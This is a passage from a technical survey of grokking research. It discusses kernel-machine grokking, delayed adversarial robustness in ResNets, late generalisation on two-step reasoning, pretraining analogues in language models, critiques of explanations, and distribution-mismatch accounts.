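The team suggests looking for the same effect in real tasks, which often include irrelevant inputs, and asking why if it doesn't appear. That is a good question for the simplification proposal, because photographs are full of irrelevant detail, yet image networks rarely grok under standard conditions. One possible reason is that useful visual features, unlike the rule for modular addition, give some accuracy on new images even when only partly learned.

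### Grokking with no training loss

In both of these learners, a penalty on complexity drives the change. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking with no such penalty and no gradient descent. They used a kernel machine, which predicts from a fixed measure of resemblance between inputs and so can't normally learn features. A method called the Recursive Feature Machine adds feature learning by repeating three steps:

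1. fit the training data exactly with the current measure of resemblance;
2. measure how strongly each input, and each pair of inputs, affects the predictions;
3. use the result to change the measure of resemblance.

One version measures the resemblance of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ as

$$k(x,x') = (x^\top M x')^2, \qquad M \leftarrow \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} J_j J_j^\top\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $J_j$ records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly at training example $j$. The matrix $M$ starts as the identity, which treats all inputs alike.

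On addition modulo 61, training loss was zero in every round because the method solves for an exact fit. Test accuracy stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose sharply to 100%. Subtraction, multiplication and division gave similar curves. This meets the definition of grokking, but the length of the delay isn't comparable with delays in neural networks because each round is a complete fit rather than a small training step.

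The result shows that several parts of earlier explanations are not necessary, since here no training loss remains to drive further learning, no weights shrink under weight decay, and no optimiser gets stuck on rounding errors. Scoring by accuracy does not fully explain the sudden rise either, because the test loss was also flat in the early rounds, even for the correct answer alone.

The matrix $M$, however, changed steadily from the start. One block of it links each possible value of the first number with each possible value of the second, giving 3,721 entries modulo 61. By the end, the entry for $a$ and $b$ depended only on either $a-b$ or $a+b$, according to the task, so the block contained 61 distinct values. (For multiplication and division, the pattern appears after one replaces each nonzero number with its exponent, as in the earlier comparison of division with subtraction.) The block's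 distance from this pattern fell almost linearly over the first ten rounds, although test loss did not improve in most of them.

This is a clear simplification by description length, because 61 numbers are enough to specify the finished block. Effective rank could fail to show it, since Mallinar and colleagues point out that the useful features for modular arithmetic are not low-rank.

They also tested whether the pattern is enough to produce generalisation. An ordinary kernel machine did better than the recursive method when they gave it a matrix with the right pattern and random values. In a neural network trained on 17.5% of the table, transforming the inputs in the same way brought test accuracy to 100% within several hundred epochs, with little delay. Without the transformation, the network had not reached 100% after 3,000 epochs. Ordinary networks developed the same pattern in their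 first layer as they grokked. They also proved that a related kernel machine with such a pattern, trained on the whole table, carries out a version of the wave-based method for modular arithmetic.

These experiments strongly support the idea that generalisation comes late because useful features develop late. They do not explain why repeated fitting produces such an orderly matrix when nothing in the method explicitly rewards order.

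### Image networks that become robust late

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Changes too small for a person to notice can fool a network that classifies ordinary test images well. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, created new adversarial examples throughout training and recorded how often networks classified them correctly.

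They trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost matched ordinary test accuracy after about 200,000. They used neither weight decay nor enlarged starting weights in this experiment. They saw the same pattern, which they named delayed robustness, in other image networks and in a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare.

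Accuracy on ordinary held-out images had risen much earlier, so this isn't grokking by the standard definition. The "always" in the title depends on a wider definition, in which a network groks if it improves late on at least one set of examples. Humayun and colleagues also found delayed robustness in networks that grokked in the usual sense, including a transformer trained on modular addition.

Humayun and colleagues measured local complexity, the density of a network's linear regions, around the data. It rose while the network fitted its training set, then fell before robustness improved. As it fell, the boundaries between regions moved away from the data and gathered where the network switches from one class to another.

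The function therefore became simpler around the examples and more complicated at the borders between classes, so whether a measure shows simplification depends on where it is taken. If the same happens in other cases, "moving to a simpler solution" may sometimes mean moving complexity to places where it does less harm.

Humayun and colleagues saw delayed robustness in ResNets from which they had removed batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales a layer's activity using averages over each batch. Putting it back prevented the effect or postponed it considerably. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet collection, the density of regions around the data kept rising throughout training. The researchers have no theory of why the boundaries move so late.

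*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, a follow-up from November 2026, extends the finding to a larger language model. It reports that robustness and the movement of region boundaries emerged together in Pythia 160M, a 160-million-parameter model trained on The Pile, a large text collection. It measured robustness with AutoAttack, a set of attacks, so the result doesn't depend on the single attack that Humayun and colleagues used. The late improvement is still in robustness, not ordinary test accuracy.

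### Reasoning in two steps

The strongest case of grokking in a larger network comes from Wang and colleagues, whose work also appears in the discussion of critical dataset size. They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer on an invented world with 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 basic facts, for 40,000 in all. They also trained the network on conclusions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of Barack's wife, and it had to answer without writing out the intermediate step.

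With 7.2 training conclusions per basic fact, training accuracy passed 99% at about step 14,000. Accuracy on held-out conclusions had not exceeded 9.2% by then, and it became almost perfect only after about 50 times as many steps. This is clearly grokking on a task that isn't arithmetic. With 18 conclusions per fact, held-out accuracy reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training set, so the delay disappeared.

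Wang and colleagues showed the network 5% of the basic facts only on their own, never as part of a conclusion, during training. On conclusions that combined these facts, however, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

To find out why, the team replaced parts of the network's internal activity with activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed. This revealed the circuit described earlier, which stores one copy of the facts in the lower layers for the first step and another in the upper layers for the second. Training never required the network to store an upper-layer copy of a fact that did not appear in the second step.

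Comparisons, such as which of two people is older, don't have this problem. The lower layers can look up both ages at once, so one copy of each fact is enough. On this task, the network again generalised late, and it also succeeded with facts it had seen only on their own.

The finished network for two-step questions is simpler than a table of every conclusion, but it isn't the simplest possible solution, because it stores many facts twice. A network that uses the same weights in several layers could store them once, and Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights this way improved accuracy on conclusions from the set-aside facts. The architecture therefore affects which simple solutions training can find.

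Because the second lookup became important only gradually during the long delay, Wang and colleagues think the network was probably going straight from question to answer before it grokked. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes this. It studied transformers that share weights between layers and found that, on familiar kinds of question, those that hadn't grokked followed the same reasoning path as those that had. It argues that the path exists early and that grokking gradually connects memorised facts to it.

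If that holds more widely, late generalisation on such tasks happens when a model extends one method to more facts, rather than replacing a memorising method with a general one. However, sharing weights could itself make the reasoning path appear earlier, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. The same paper questions whether a grokked transformer can use its general method on new facts, which matters to anyone hoping to improve models' reasoning by training them for longer.

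*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) tried to produce grokking on questions about real people and places from the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset. It added data to raise the ratio of conclusions to facts, then trained a network like that of Wang and colleagues for up to about 300,000 steps. It looked for a late jump in accuracy on new combinations of entities and relations, a harder test than held-out examples of the familiar kind. Training could end as soon as a jump appeared, and the paper reports the best of three runs, which it says differed by only one or two percentage points. Because the dataset needed these additions, the experiment is better evidence that people can induce grokking on real facts than that it happens without added data.

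### Language models in pretraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. It usually goes through the text about once. There is no small training set to fit perfectly, and the abilities people care about, such as answering mathematics questions, differ from predicting text. Researchers therefore have to adapt the definition of grokking before they can look for it.

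In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten saved copies of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters. They counted a passage of training text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

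The researchers did not find grokking in the model as a whole, which would have meant memorising most of the training data first and answering most test questions correctly much later. They report "local" grokking instead. They grouped training passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then matched groups with similar content. In the matched pairs, test accuracy jumped after the loss on the training passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later.

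The grouping weakens this evidence. If a group contains only questions that the model starts to answer correctly at a certain step, the group's accuracy has to jump at that step, even if accuracy on the whole test rises smoothly. Only the timing of the jump relative to the matched passages can be informative, and that depends on how good the matching is. The team also focused on passages that the model memorised early, which leave more time for a delay to appear. Low loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model memorised a passage in the ordinary sense, because, as the paper notes, the loss on some text can level off before the model has trained on it.

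The measurements inside the model are more relevant to simplification. In every layer, OLMoE sends each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues compared the sequences of experts that different passages used. The sequences were almost identical at first and diverged as the model memorised the passages. After the loss had levelled off, they became more alike again, with passages sharing more experts, although their routes through the final layer grew further apart.

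The similarity of the routes was strongly correlated with benchmark accuracy, with absolute correlations of more than 0.92 in all four areas, while training loss was much less correlated with it. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from at most ten saved copies of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

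Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticise this study for fine-tuning the model before testing it and for defining grokking by training loss, with no held-out set for comparison. They tested grammar instead, using items that each pair a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. An item counts as exposed if the key phrase from either sentence appears word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

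In models with 60 million parameters, accuracy reached 80% on exposed items before it did on unexposed ones.

| Grammatical rule | Example of the contrast | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | this sketch / this sketches | 100–500 |
| Subject and verb, first set | Paula references / Paula reference | 300–500 |
| Subject and verb, second set | students perform / student perform | 300–900 |
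| Irregular past forms | the mushroom went / the mushroom gone | 500–600 |
| Sentences with "there" | there is soon to / there is willing to | 400–500 |

The run lasted 2,000 steps, and the team saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. A sixth set of items that met the selection criteria showed no delay. Random splits of the same size did not reproduce the delays, so the number of items in each group can't explain them. But random splits don't control for other differences between the groups. Phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner, so exposed items might be easier even if seeing the exact phrase made no difference.

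The results don't meet the usual definition of grokking either, so the title calls them an analogue. Accuracy on exposed items is only 80% when the delay begins, on a test where guessing gets 50%. A phrase counts as exposed if it appears anywhere in the 2,000 steps, so some phrases may have appeared only after the model passed the threshold.

The evidence on whether the model became simpler is mixed. The number of bits needed to encode unexposed phrases fell mostly during the delay. In Alice's message, however, these bits encode the data once Bob has the model, so the fall shows better prediction rather than a shorter model. The effective rank of the differences between the model's internal representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was higher after generalisation than before. Muckatira and colleagues conclude that the model spreads grammatical knowledge over more directions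 rather than concentrating it in a few. This differs from the falling rank in many transformers trained on arithmetic, although those studies measured weights or overall activity.

### Is grokking worth explaining?

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that grokking matters much in practice, partly because attempts to observe it in realistic conditions have failed. They add that the known cases on other kinds of data relied on greatly enlarged starting weights, as in *Omnigrok*. They cite the useless inputs that Miller and colleagues added to their data as another artificial way to produce grokking.

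The newer evidence mostly supports them if we define grokking strictly. The largest model in these studies did not grok as a whole, and in the grammar experiment the delays were short and started from a modest level of accuracy. Delayed robustness appears on natural images without enlarged weights, but robustness is a different kind of accuracy. The experiments on two-step reasoning show that grokking doesn't require arithmetic or a very small network, but they used invented facts in carefully controlled proportions. Golechha's runs on real-world tasks may be an exception. Grokking also occurs in Gaussian processes and kernel machines, but again on artificial data.

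Their second criticism is of the explanations. To show how easily a theory can fit a curve after the fact, they counted how many of a network's parameters were prime after rounding. The count tracked test performance in examples of both grokking and double descent, without using any test answers, but nobody would conclude that prime parameters make networks generalise. Any complexity measure that falls as a network groks could likewise track performance without explaining it. To be more than a description, a measure has to predict something new, such as when another network will generalise or how a network will perform if researchers change its complexity directly.

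Jeffares and van der Schaar still think grokking is worth studying, as an extreme case for testing general theories of learning in experiments small enough to run without large computers. Their examples of useful results include measures that reveal steady progress behind a sudden jump, and Prieto and colleagues' more stable replacement for softmax. By this standard, the simplification proposal matters most if it helps explain ordinary training, where a network may become simpler without any visible delay.

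### A mismatch between training and test data

Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking Explained*, attribute grokking to a difference between the training and test distributions. They built a dataset of four classes, each with two subclasses, and made one or more subclasses rare in training but not in testing. In a training set of 2,000 examples, for instance, each rare subclass might have 84 examples and each common one 416.

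The subclasses were clusters of points, all equally far apart, so the network could not learn about one subclass from examples of another. When the team removed a subclass from training, test accuracy plateaued. When they put back as little as 1% of its usual share, the network fitted the training set early and generalised late. This also happened with 4,000 and 5,000 training examples, where balanced data produced less of a delay. In a second dataset, the subclasses of each class lay close together, and networks generalised late even to subclasses that were missing from training.

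This account explains some things that simplification alone does not. It predicts that the held-out examples a network gets wrong during the delay will be those of the rare kind. It also explains why a few rare examples can determine whether a network generalises at all, and why the composition of the data matters more than the amount. In two-step reasoning, the ratio of conclusions to facts similarly matters more than the amount of data, although Wang and colleagues explain this by circuit efficiency.

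The mismatch doesn't explain why a network that has already fitted the rare examples should take so long to generalise from them. Carvalho and colleagues suggest that the few examples had their effect only after weight decay had simplified the network by making its internal representation sparser. The experiments also don't isolate the mismatch, because every network had weight decay and starting weights eight times the standard size, a known way to produce grokking. They show that a mismatch can change the delay under those conditions, but not that it is enough to cause one.

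For modular addition, a mismatch of this kind seems too small to matter. A random 30% of the table modulo 113 contains about 34 training pairs for each of the 113 possible answers, usually between 29 and 39. No answer is nearly as rare as the subclasses that caused problems in the experiments. A small random sample could still differ from the full table in some less obvious way, but a proponent of this explanation would have to identify the difference.

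*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) summarises a 2024 argument by Zhou and colleagues that networks learn smooth, low-frequency patterns first. In their account, these patterns may dominate the training set without predicting the test set, and generalisation begins once the network learns higher-frequency patterns that do predict it. If smoothness counts as simplicity, a network that groks in this way moves from a simpler solution to a more complicated one.
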